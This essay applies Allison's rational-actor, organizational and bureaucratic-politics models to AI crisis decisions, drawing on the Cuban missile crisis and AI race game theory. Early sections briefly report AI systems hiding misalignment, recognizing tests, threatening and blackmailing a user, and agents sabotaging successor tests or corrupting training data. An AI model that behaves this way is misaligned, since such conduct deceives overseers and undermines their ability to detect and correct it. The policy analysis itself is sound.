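# Unitary Rational Actor versus Bureaucratic Politics Models of AI Crisis Decisions

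## The decision to be explained and Allison's three models

In an AI crisis decision, someone must choose what to do with a potentially dangerous AI system under time pressure and with incomplete evidence. Typically, a company or government receives evidence that a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and someone then has to choose whether to keep it running.

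Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to explain choices of this kind. One approach treats the state (or the company) as a unitary rational actor, as if it were one person who picks whatever best serves one set of aims. The bureaucratic politics approach treats the outcome as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, described both approaches in a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He also described a third, in which large organizations do what their procedures have prepared them to do.

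The disagreement matters in practice because a company that behaves like one rational person should make a safer decision when it has better evidence of danger. If companies don't behave this way, the same evidence might lead one to pause and another to do nothing.

### The options and the people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly than the definition above, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This covers an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack one of its users. Nobody intended those messages, but it is much less clear that the chatbot was pursuing a goal. Decision-makers mostly see behavior and have to judge whether an unwanted goal is causing it.

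That judgment is getting harder. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on turning AI research over to AI agents, models are becoming better at hiding misalignment and at recognizing when they are being tested, so a clean test result is only weak evidence that a model is aligned. Misaligned agents have also already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The paper calls the worst case a "misalignment cycle", in which agents doing research inside a company sabotage the tests of their successor or corrupt its training data, and the company unknowingly deploys a system that is more capable and still misaligned. If this is a real possibility, waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the suspect system may help produce that evidence.

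The main options are these, and decision-makers can combine several of them:

- Carry on. This is usually also the default, the thing that happens if the participants fail to agree, because a training run continues until somebody stops it.
- Watch the system more closely, perhaps with less access to other computers.
- Retrain it, at the risk that it learns only to hide the behavior.
- Return to an older model that people trust more.
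- Pause training, deployment or both.
- Disclose the evidence to a government, to other companies or to the public.

In some places, the law limits a company's choice about whether to disclose an AI incident. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, lists California, New York and the European Union as the three jurisdictions that require companies to report such incidents. It adds that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

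*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes much more drastic measures for catastrophes in which people can regain control of a system only by accepting extreme losses. Against a system that deliberately resists, the measures escalate from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and finally to cutting off electricity and accepting terrible collateral damage. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. People then make much of the decision when they install the circuit-breaker, before the crisis. But many crisis decisions come well before any of these measures, while a company still controls the system and could stop it.

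Inside a company, the decision usually involves the researchers who found the evidence, their managers, security staff, lawyers, the product teams whose customers use the model, the chief executive and, if the situation is serious enough, the board. Many companies also have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* and found that these frameworks gave limited guidance on emergencies. They also found no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Someone therefore has to judge that there is a crisis before the company can decide how to respond.

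In the US government, a natural forum for AI crisis decisions is the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the President. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at the research organization RAND in which participants played members of that committee. The players first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later, in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses that suited China, terrorists or a rogue AI were incompatible. Many players also noted that most people with the skills to analyze AI models work in the private sector, so the government might need AI companies' help to understand what it was facing.

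Even if a President and a chief executive agreed, they would not control the whole field. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind other developers. And once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), there is no longer one company to supervise.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. A US spy plane photographed the sites on October 14, the same day that President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told a television audience that there was no evidence of such missiles. Kennedy learned of the photographs on the morning of October 16 and convened a group of advisers, the ExCom. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists six options they considered: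 do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Castro in secret, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade the island. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. On October 22 Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade implied a state of war. Some Soviet ships turned back. On October 26 Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy answered only the first message, but his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be leaving anyway. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on October 28.

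The Cuban missile crisis looks like an unpromising case for anyone who thinks that bureaucracies shape decisions. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the White House and the Kremlin handled it with relatively little input from the bureaucracies that normally take part in foreign policy. Allison chose the case partly for that reason. One would most expect a government to act like a single rational person when a small group is deciding under extreme threat, so any trace of routine or bargaining there is especially strong evidence that these processes matter. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one event, and the State Department's summary shows that readers of the same history can disagree about how much the organizations mattered.

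### One chess player or several

Allison begins with the claim that people who explain foreign policy rely on models they rarely state, and that these models shape what they notice. He compares a model to a fishing net whose mesh affects which fish the analyst catches, and adds that it also affects which pond he fishes in. For example, the standard explanation of Pearl Harbor, that the attack was Japan's solution to the problem of American pressure, already assumes a single "Japan" with one problem, looking for one solution.

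People who write that "OpenAI decided" or "Washington responded" are treating a company or a government as a single actor. Sometimes this assumption is explicit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race toward AI with human-level general abilities, with the United States and China as the two main players.

Allison illustrates his three models with someone who watches chess on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. The obvious guess is that a single player is moving the pieces in order to win, which is Model I, the rational actor. After several games, the watcher might notice the king's rook, its bishop and their pawns repeatedly attacking according to a fixed plan, and suspect a loose alliance of semi-independent organizations, each moving its own pieces by standard procedure. This is Model II, organizational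 routines. The watcher might also see the black rook make a move that loses Black a knight and gains the team nothing, but leaves the rook as the main guardian of the "palace" on its side of the board. This might suggest several players with different aims who share the pieces and bargain over the moves, which Allison calls Model III, internal bargaining.

Suppose an AI company keeps a suspect model running for a week after the first warning. A Model I analyst asks what the company stood to gain by waiting. A Model II analyst asks which teams received the warning and what their procedures told them to do with it. A Model III analyst asks who wanted to stop, who didn't, and which of them had the authority.

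Allison thought Model I was a productive shorthand for many purposes and did not want to abolish it. He used "model" to mean a conceptual scheme, a way of setting up the question, and did not think any of the three was a finished theory.

The work went through several versions. Harvard's Department of Government accepted Allison's dissertation in January 1968, and that August RAND issued a condensed version for the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association. The *American Political Science Review* published an article-length version in September 1969, and the book, *Essence of Decision*, followed in 1971. In 1999 Allison and Philip Zelikow published a rewritten edition that drew on Kennedy's secret tapes of the ExCom meetings. In 1971 Allison could only guess that Kennedy had made a private arrangement over the missiles in Turkey, but later evidence confirmed it.

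The "rational policy," "organizational process" and "bureaucratic politics" models of 1968 eventually became the "rational actor," "organizational behavior" and "governmental politics" models. Early readers had argued so heatedly about the labels that Allison suggested thinking of the models as I, II and III.

### What a good explanation has to predict

Allison saw that an imaginative analyst can use Model I to find a rational motive for almost anything a government does, and anyone applying the model to AI will soon meet the same problem. If a company pauses, the analyst can say it was protecting its reputation, and if it carries on, that it was protecting its lead. The other two models have a similar weakness, because after the fact an analyst can nearly always find a procedure or a quarrel that seems to explain the decision. A story that fits the facts is therefore weak evidence for a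 model, and an explanation is useful when it predicts something that the other models do not.

In 1968, while the war was still going on, Allison used the three models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. Model I predicted surrender when the costs of fighting outweighed the benefits. Model II implied a later date, because the organizations that report on a war tend to underestimate its costs and no organization prepares plans for surrender. Model III also implied a delay, because officials who have staked their careers on a war rarely conclude that it is lost, so surrender has to wait until power shifts toward people who already doubted the war. Allison had examined five past surrenders, and none came at the point when costs began to outweigh benefits. That counts against the simplest version of Model I, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the other two. All three forecasts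 assumed that North Vietnam would eventually surrender, which it never did.

The three models also apply to an AI company with evidence of misalignment. Under Model I, the outcome should depend on the strength of the evidence and how much the company would lose by stopping, so replacing one competent executive with another should change nothing. Model II predicts that the company will choose from its repertoire of prepared actions. If it has never practiced going back to an older AI system, it won't do so quickly, even when that is plainly the best option. Under Model III, changing who participates or how much authority they have can change the outcome even if the evidence stays the same.

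RAND's exercises can't distinguish the models in this way and weren't designed to. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack, but a single rational actor would also respond differently to China and to a rogue AI. Evidence for Model III would have been players who agreed about the attacker but still gave different advice depending on the offices they represented. Smith and colleagues asked their players to represent the interests of their assigned positions, so a later version of the exercise could check for this pattern.

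### Allison's models and misaligned AI

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply Allison's three models to a decision about a misaligned AI. An obscure study may do so, or may use the same ideas without Allison's name, but there is no established body of work. The closest publications address other subjects. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) cites *Essence of Decision*, but it is about how to test AI models for use in foreign policy. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that writers on the AI race neglect bureaucracy in favor of computing power, energy, talent and capital. That argument is similar in spirit to Allison's, but it concerns rivalry between states rather than a decision to switch off a dangerous system.

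Research on loss of control covers the relevant crises but has a different purpose. Gruetzemacher surveys response plans from RAND, Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others, and describes none of them as an application of Allison. These plans are mostly advice about what governments and companies should do in an emergency. Allison's models instead address whether a real company would follow that advice with a valuable model running and its own staff divided.

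## The company or state as one rational actor

In Allison's Model I, the government has one set of aims, one list of options and one estimate of the consequences, and it chooses the option whose consequences it prefers. It therefore becomes less likely to choose an option when the option's drawbacks grow or its chance of working falls, and more likely when the reverse happens.

A Model I account explains the American blockade as the best option available. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union improve its nuclear position and made American warnings look empty. Diplomacy was slow, and the missiles might have been ready before the diplomats finished. An air strike would have killed Russians, and the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. A blockade showed resolve, left Khrushchev to choose the next step, and meant that any fighting would start at sea in the Caribbean,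 where the United States was much stronger.

Analysts often reason backward from an action to its aim. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, who studied Soviet strategy, explained the missiles in Cuba this way. They argued that a modest number of medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba, but Khrushchev also sent longer-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot. They concluded that he wanted to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons.

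An outside observer can do the same with an AI company. Suppose the company withdraws a suspect model from its customers but keeps using it for its own research. Its aim is then more likely to be protecting its reputation than preventing a catastrophe. This inference holds only if somebody chose both actions, and it fails if one office withdrew the model and the research team never heard about it. Allison also noticed that when a Model I prediction fails, analysts tend to say that the government made a mistake, which makes Model I even harder to test.

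### The case for ignoring the inside

The main attraction of Model I is that the analyst needs to know so little. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear war is unlikely when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, and that having equal numbers of weapons isn't enough. He reached this conclusion by asking whether a rational government could ever gain by striking first, rather than by surveying past wars. He found that it could, but only if the other side's weapons were vulnerable. He needed some knowledge of missiles to make this argument, but he didn't need to know about disputes within the Soviet government.

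Model III requires far more inside information, and Allison admitted that the amount needed is often overwhelming. This information is particularly hard to get for AI companies, because outsiders can observe their releases, prices and data centers but not their meetings.

Model I also saves analysts effort, which they can put into studying how rivals affect one another. According to Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, this is the main reason scholars of international relations treat states as single actors. The simplification is probably worthwhile for some questions about AI. For example, if any lab that paused alone would lose its customers without changing the overall danger, it may not matter much who runs the lab.

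### What Allison left out

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, both political scientists, thought that Allison had made his rational actor far too simple. They sort models of policymaking by asking whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share the same goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. The possible answers make twelve boxes. Model I belongs in the simplest box, with one perfectly rational decision-maker who knows everything relevant. (Models II and III are harder to place and partly overlap.)

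The typology is useful because it separates being united from being well informed. A government can be uncertain, or even muddled, and still act as one. If an AI company badly underestimates a danger, that does not show it is divided.

Bendor and Hammond would give the rational actor several aims. Allison's Model I analyst tends to look for the one objective that explains an action, but they point out that people with only one objective are normally called monomaniacs. The Soviet leaders may have cared most about the nuclear balance and still have wanted to defend Cuba. Even if placing the missiles was not the best way to defend Cuba, its defense could still have played a part in the decision. This objection weakens the inference that Horelick and Rush drew, and it applies equally to the company that kept its suspect model for research. The company may want both to protect its reputation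 and to prevent a catastrophe, and may have weighed those aims in a way that outsiders dislike.

When a decision has consequences at different times, the analyst also has to ask how patient the actor is. Allison's actor picks a solution to a problem and is finished, whereas Kennedy worried about a reputation for firmness that might last for years. Two actors with identical goals can make different choices because one cares less about the distant future.

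Allison also leaves uncertainty out of Model I. Bad weather could have spoiled an air strike, and the Americans disagreed about why the missiles were in Cuba. A proper model therefore has to specify the actor's attitude toward risk.

The most serious omission is the opponent. In a crisis, the best option usually depends on what somebody else does. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with American inspections of Cuba. If the United States inspects closely, the Soviet Union does better not to send missiles. If no missiles are coming, the United States would rather not pay for close inspection. But if inspection is casual, the Soviet Union does better to send missiles, and the United States then wants to inspect closely. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. An auditor and an AI lab tempted to cut corners could easily end up in the same position.

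Bendor and Hammond concede that some of the necessary mathematics, especially on uncertainty about an opponent's motives, didn't exist when Allison wrote. They still conclude that *Essence of Decision* never gave rational choice a fair test, because Allison compared his two new models with a baseline that was almost certain to do worse. This seems right, though it doesn't show that a better Model I would have outperformed the other two.

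### A lab that decides not to pause

Here is what a slightly better Model I looks like for a lab with evidence that its newest model may be misaligned. Let p be the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if the lab carries on, L the loss from the catastrophe, and C the cost of pausing. Let r be the chance that a rival causes the same loss anyway. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is r + p(1 − r) when the lab carries on and r when it pauses. Pausing therefore removes p(1 − r) of the risk, and the lab should pause if

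p × L × (1 − r) > C.

Suppose L is 1000, C is 10 and p is 2%. With no dangerous rival, r is zero and pausing avoids an expected loss of 20. That is more than C, so the lab pauses. If r is 0.6, pausing avoids a loss of only 8 and the lab continues. If the evidence then gets worse and p rises to 3%, pausing avoids a loss of 12 and the lab pauses again.

Even if everyone at this lab agreed about the aims, the evidence and the numbers, they would still keep a dangerous model running with p at 2% and r at 0.6. A failure to pause therefore doesn't prove that internal politics, such as the product team overruling the safety team, drove the decision.

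Bendor and Hammond's other additions also affect the decision. When p is 3%, the lab pauses. But if the catastrophe would come next year, and the lab counts a loss next year at four-fifths of its size, pausing is worth only 9.6 and the lab continues, though a more patient lab with the same evidence would pause.

Uncertainty can even make it rational to wait. Suppose r is still 0.6 and the lab thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, with a test due in a week that will settle which. If it has to decide now, it should pause, at a cost of 10. If it waits and the answer is 1%, it can carry on with an expected loss of 4, and if the answer is 5%, it can pause for 10. The average is 7. So waiting is sensible as long as the extra week adds less than 3 to the expected loss. A company that leaves a suspect model running for a week may be disorganized or divided, or it may be waiting for a test result.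 (This assumes that the model can't fool the test.)

Rivals' responses can matter more than any of this. The formula treats r as fixed, but other labs may react to a pause, and a one-point change in r can outweigh a substantial change in the lab's own evidence. When p was 2%, the lab continued. If its pause would persuade rivals to be slightly more careful, so that r falls from 0.60 to 0.59, pausing is worth 18 and the lab should stop. If p is 3% but the pause would encourage rivals to speed up, so that r rises from 0.60 to 0.61, pausing is worth only 2 and the lab should continue.

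But an analyst who can choose r after the fact can justify either decision, and safety tests are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 3% one. A real test of the model would require someone to write down estimates of p, r and C before the decision. Without those estimates, the analyst can still check whether the lab responds to news about its rivals, since the formula makes a pause more worthwhile when a rival becomes safer.

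### Racing as a game of chicken

That prediction can reverse if getting ahead brings a prize. Bendor and Hammond use the game of chicken, in which two players can each concede or act aggressively. In the version below, two AI labs can each hold back or race. Each pair of numbers gives Lab A's payoff first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 8 |
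| **Lab A races** | 8, −3 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A does best by racing and gaining 8. If B races, A does best by holding back, since losing 3 is better than losing 10. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither lab could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two such equilibria in which each lab makes a definite choice, and in both, one lab races while the other gives way. Each lab prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way, and rationality alone doesn't determine which lab that will be.

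The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which neither lab can predict the other. Suppose B races with probability q. Holding back gives A an average of −3q, and racing gives it 8(1 − q) − 10q, or 8 − 18q. A is indifferent when these are equal, which happens when q is 8/15, or about 53%. The game is symmetrical, so A also races with probability 8/15. Both labs therefore race about 28% of the time, and both hold back about 22% of the time. Each gets −1.6 on average, which is worse than the zero they would get if both always held back.

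So two united and perfectly rational labs can end up in the outcome both most want to avoid more than a quarter of the time. This becomes less likely if the disaster is worse. If the payoff when both race is −100 instead of −10, each lab races only about 8% of the time, and both race in about 0.6% of cases.

Bendor and Hammond say that most of their students begin a course expecting rational choice theory to explain an outcome by the fact that somebody wanted it. But in the game of chicken, the players can collide even though neither wants to, so Allison's method of inferring an actor's aim from what happened would go badly wrong.

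### Models of the AI race

The best-known formal model of an AI race treats each developer as a single actor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

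A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the harm balance at s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. If μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%, and halving their enmity lowers it to 60%.

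Surprisingly, with two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that discovers it is weak cuts safety to compensate. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger is lowest when all the teams are ignorant. Learning something can leave competing rational decision-makers worse off, but it can't hurt a single one, which can always ignore what it learned.

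Each team picks a value of s and carries it out without internal disagreement. This matters for one of the paper's recommendations, to encourage teams to merge, since in most situations fewer teams means less danger. The model treats two merged teams as one actor with one set of aims, but two real companies would bring their old loyalties and quarrels with them, and somebody would have to settle how much safety the new company should aim for.

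*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is a more recent model in which two firms respond to each other over time and can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, representing something like the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, a leading firm stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible.

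*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler calculation with the same pattern. Each player commits to always developing safely or always developing unsafely. Only unsafe development is stable when its risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable when that risk is above about 92%. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other, whereas in chicken each does best by doing the opposite of the other. To predict how one rational lab will respond to another's pause, an analyst therefore also has to know which game they are in.

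In the middle range, expectations decide the outcome, so public statements could help move the labs from racing to pacing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. These statements would change nothing if the labs thought the danger was low.

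Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a cheater can gain a larger lead before its rival notices. They therefore stress transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues suggest that some teams should keep their knowledge secret. Both papers assume united, rational actors, but their advice differs largely because the 2013 teams choose their safety level once, while the 2026 firms can watch each other and retaliate. Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison ignored time and opponents matters if accounting for them can reverse the recommendation.

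In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a shared rule might achieve. Each lab in the model chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Three racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same labs take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between one lab slowing down and all of them doing so is probably more informative than the numbers themselves. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the total risk falls much less than under a common rule.

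Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. This is a good Model I prediction because it could be wrong. If the signatories slowed down even though their incentives hadn't changed, the explanation would have to lie inside the companies, perhaps with the people who now had to prepare for the audits.

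### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to states. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, using cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centers. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to race. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

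The argument is explicitly about rational states. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* summarizes it as the claim that no rational state would let a rival develop a technology that could enable the rival to dominate the world. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the reasoning into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China expects a superintelligent America to leave it powerless, China therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the earlier ones, which implies about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage delays American AI by at least six months.

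Most of the objections accept the assumption of a rational actor but dispute the actor's calculations. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, losing the program either way is worth 0, and sabotage works 90% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 0, so a rational state races.

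Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a racing state would also have to pay to protect its data centers and would face further escalation if it persisted. They add that the threat could be useful even if it only steered the state away from the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little supervision. In the example, the reply works only if the added losses from protection and escalation exceed 10.

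*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

Unusually, Delaney also questions whether each state would act as a single actor. Delaney considers it somewhat accurate to treat China as a unified actor, but in the United States many private companies make key decisions about AI. Delaney defends the simplification by arguing that the US government would probably take more control once China started attacking. That is plausible, but deterrence is supposed to work before the first attack, while the companies are still deciding how fast to go. Chief executives who expect the government to deal with China may not be deterred by a threat that would deter the President.

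Some of Delaney's own points also concern people inside the two governments. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might be slow to see a threat. American hawks might prevail because backing down looks weak, even if negotiating would serve the country better. China might also find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start the sabotage. Delaney is less confident in the argument because of these possibilities, but doesn't explain when the hawks would win or who could stop them.

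Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states would have the foresight to take such drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in part that it takes little to get intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects or military cyber units to prepare attacks on data centers, because such work is already their mandate even when the stakes are low.

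This is a good answer, but it no longer treats the state as a rational actor. Agencies that prepare attacks because it is their job will do so whether or not an attack would serve the country's aims. Their mandate also covers only preparation. Somebody would still have to order a missile strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country, and Hendrycks and Khoja can't explain that order by pointing to the agencies' everyday duties.

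## Organizations following routines

If an intelligence agency prepares to sabotage foreign data centers because sabotage is its job, it is behaving as Model II predicts, following procedures it adopted before any crisis began. Allison borrowed much of Model II from Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how businesses and other organizations make decisions.

The process begins when leaders divide up a problem that is too big for any one office. In Washington, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department handles fighting and the CIA handles spying. Each organization then sees its part of the problem through its own priorities, which staff pick up through training and promotion. Allison gives the example of Kennedy's first budget, which gave the Air Force about 4% more money but a smaller share of military spending. The Air Force worked hard to protect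 its share, so it reacted angrily, which puzzled civilians in the Pentagon.

Each organization next responds with a routine it has rehearsed, because hundreds of people can't act together without practice. It has only a small set of these routines, and the crisis may require something outside that set. In 1914 the Russian czar could order full mobilization or none, because his army had no procedure for partial mobilization.

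Leaders can choose which organization acts and which of its plans it uses. They can also interfere with the details, but they rarely have time to design a new plan. Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was like punching a feather bed that ended up looking the same as before.

Allison's main prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. By December 7, 1941, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and a report that the Japanese consul in Honolulu was burning papers. A Model I analyst would have expected air patrols and an empty harbor, but the Navy did what it had done the day before. The Army in Hawaii did react to its warning, but better evidence of danger doesn't help much if an organization responds with the wrong plan. The Army had three prepared alerts, and its commander chose the one against sabotage.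 Allison and Zelikow (1999) point out in *Essence of Decision* that this made an air attack more damaging, because soldiers parked the planes close together to guard them and locked up the anti-aircraft ammunition.

Model II also limits what outsiders can infer about leaders' aims. If a unit is only following its routine, its behavior is not evidence of what its leaders wanted. This is a problem for Horelick and Rush, who inferred Khrushchev's purpose from the types of missile in Cuba.

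### What became of the Cuban evidence

Holland reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* that the Kennedy Library withheld 77% of the ExCom recordings until 1996 and 1997. With the new evidence, Allison and Zelikow admitted in the preface to the 1999 edition that some of the original explanations were wrong.

The layout of the Soviet missile sites is the example of organizational routine that has best withstood scrutiny. Soviet crews built the sites in Cuba exactly as they built them at home, down to the standard 750 feet between launchers for the longer-range missiles. American analysts recognized the pattern from photographs of the Soviet Union. The crews made little effort to camouflage the sites until Kennedy announced that he knew about the missiles, and then they rushed to do so. This is hard to explain as one actor's plan, since the same government had shipped the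 missiles in elaborate secrecy. It is easier to explain as the work of different organizations. A special planning group in Moscow arranged the secret shipments, while the missile regiments that built the sites had never camouflaged one before and had orders to be ready by early November.

Allison's account of the delayed U-2 flight is now much weaker evidence that organizations follow routines. On October 4, a committee called for a spy flight over western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later. In 1968 Allison blamed the State Department, which wanted something less risky, and a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA over who would fly the plane. He also reported speculation that an earlier flight had failed on October 9 and set off a second quarrel. In the 1999 version, Kennedy settled the argument on October 9 and bad weather caused the rest of the delay. So roughly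 half of the delay had nothing to do with organizations, and the rest sounds more like officials arguing than like a routine.

In a better example from the same weeks, two Cuban refugees saw what looked like missiles on the road on September 12 and 17. Their reports did not circulate until September 27 and October 1 because interrogators in Florida were processing the stories of thousands of refugees, which could cause a delay even if nobody was quarreling.

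The Air Force's strike plan is a mixed case. Kennedy was interested in a small "surgical" strike on the missiles, but the Air Force said it needed as many as 500 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Allison originally argued that the planners had built on old plans for attacking Castro and had never properly studied the small strike. They had classed the missiles as "mobile" and therefore hard to hit, although moving one took six days.

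Allison and Zelikow revised the six-day figure to perhaps 48 hours. They also found that the general in charge, Walter Sweeney, had been revising the plan since August, partly because Kennedy had asked for options. The number of sorties grew as new photographs revealed more targets. It also grew because the Air Force would not send pilots in without first attacking the anti-aircraft missiles, which was both a routine and a sensible precaution.

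The organization still shaped the choice. The planners' methods gave them at best a 90% chance of destroying a target, and Kennedy heard that they could promise to destroy only 90% of the known missiles. With two dozen launchers on the island, two or three might survive. After civilians reexamined the assumptions and low-flying planes took better photographs, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported on October 25 that a few aircraft would have a fair chance of success.

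Allison's weakest analysis was of the blockade. Witnesses said that Kennedy had ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba and that the Navy had obeyed. Allison wrote that thinking about organizations made him suspicious of this story. He worked out from where sailors boarded a freighter that the destroyers were still about 500 miles from Cuba. He took this to be the Navy's original line, and so evidence that the Navy had not obeyed. But according to the 1999 edition of his book, the original line was about 800 miles out and Kennedy had it moved to 500, so the destroyers' position was evidence that the Navy had obeyed him.

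The new account also contained a mistake. Allison and Zelikow argued that Kennedy's change had prevented a dangerous interception of the Soviet ship *Kimovsk* on the morning of October 24. History News Network reports that the journalist Michael Dobbs checked naval intelligence logs and found that the ship had turned around the day before.

The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000) that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. In a passage that Holland quotes, he complained that the "lens" sometimes "creates evidence that cannot be found."

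The complaint applies to Allison's old mistake about the blockade and to some of the newer material. Soviet anti-aircraft crews let a U-2 cross Cuba on October 14, although Khrushchev had apparently sent their missiles early to stop such flights. Allison and Zelikow suppose that nobody had written his wish into the crews' orders. That guess may be right, but they concede that the crews may have been unsure what they were seeing.

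Even evidence from the tapes has to be checked. Holland describes how Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's former historian, found serious errors in the first published transcripts, which Zelikow had co-edited. In one garbled line, Kennedy seemed to mention "signs of life," when he had actually said that he and his advisers had decided on Saturday night to begin the air strike on Tuesday.

Bernstein's verdict seems too harsh for the missile sites, where the physical evidence is good. It is fairer where Allison used Model II to fill a gap in the record.

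### Nuclear alerts outside the President's view

Some of the best evidence for Model II comes from political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, which examined how the American military handled nuclear weapons during the crisis. Allison and Zelikow use his findings alongside a story about Kennedy and the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

On October 21 Kennedy ordered a special instruction telling American crews not to fire the Jupiters without his permission, even if the Soviets attacked them. The Joint Chiefs thought existing orders were good enough, so by the next morning nobody had sent it. Kennedy saw that following the routine was dangerous and insisted, and the instruction went out that day.

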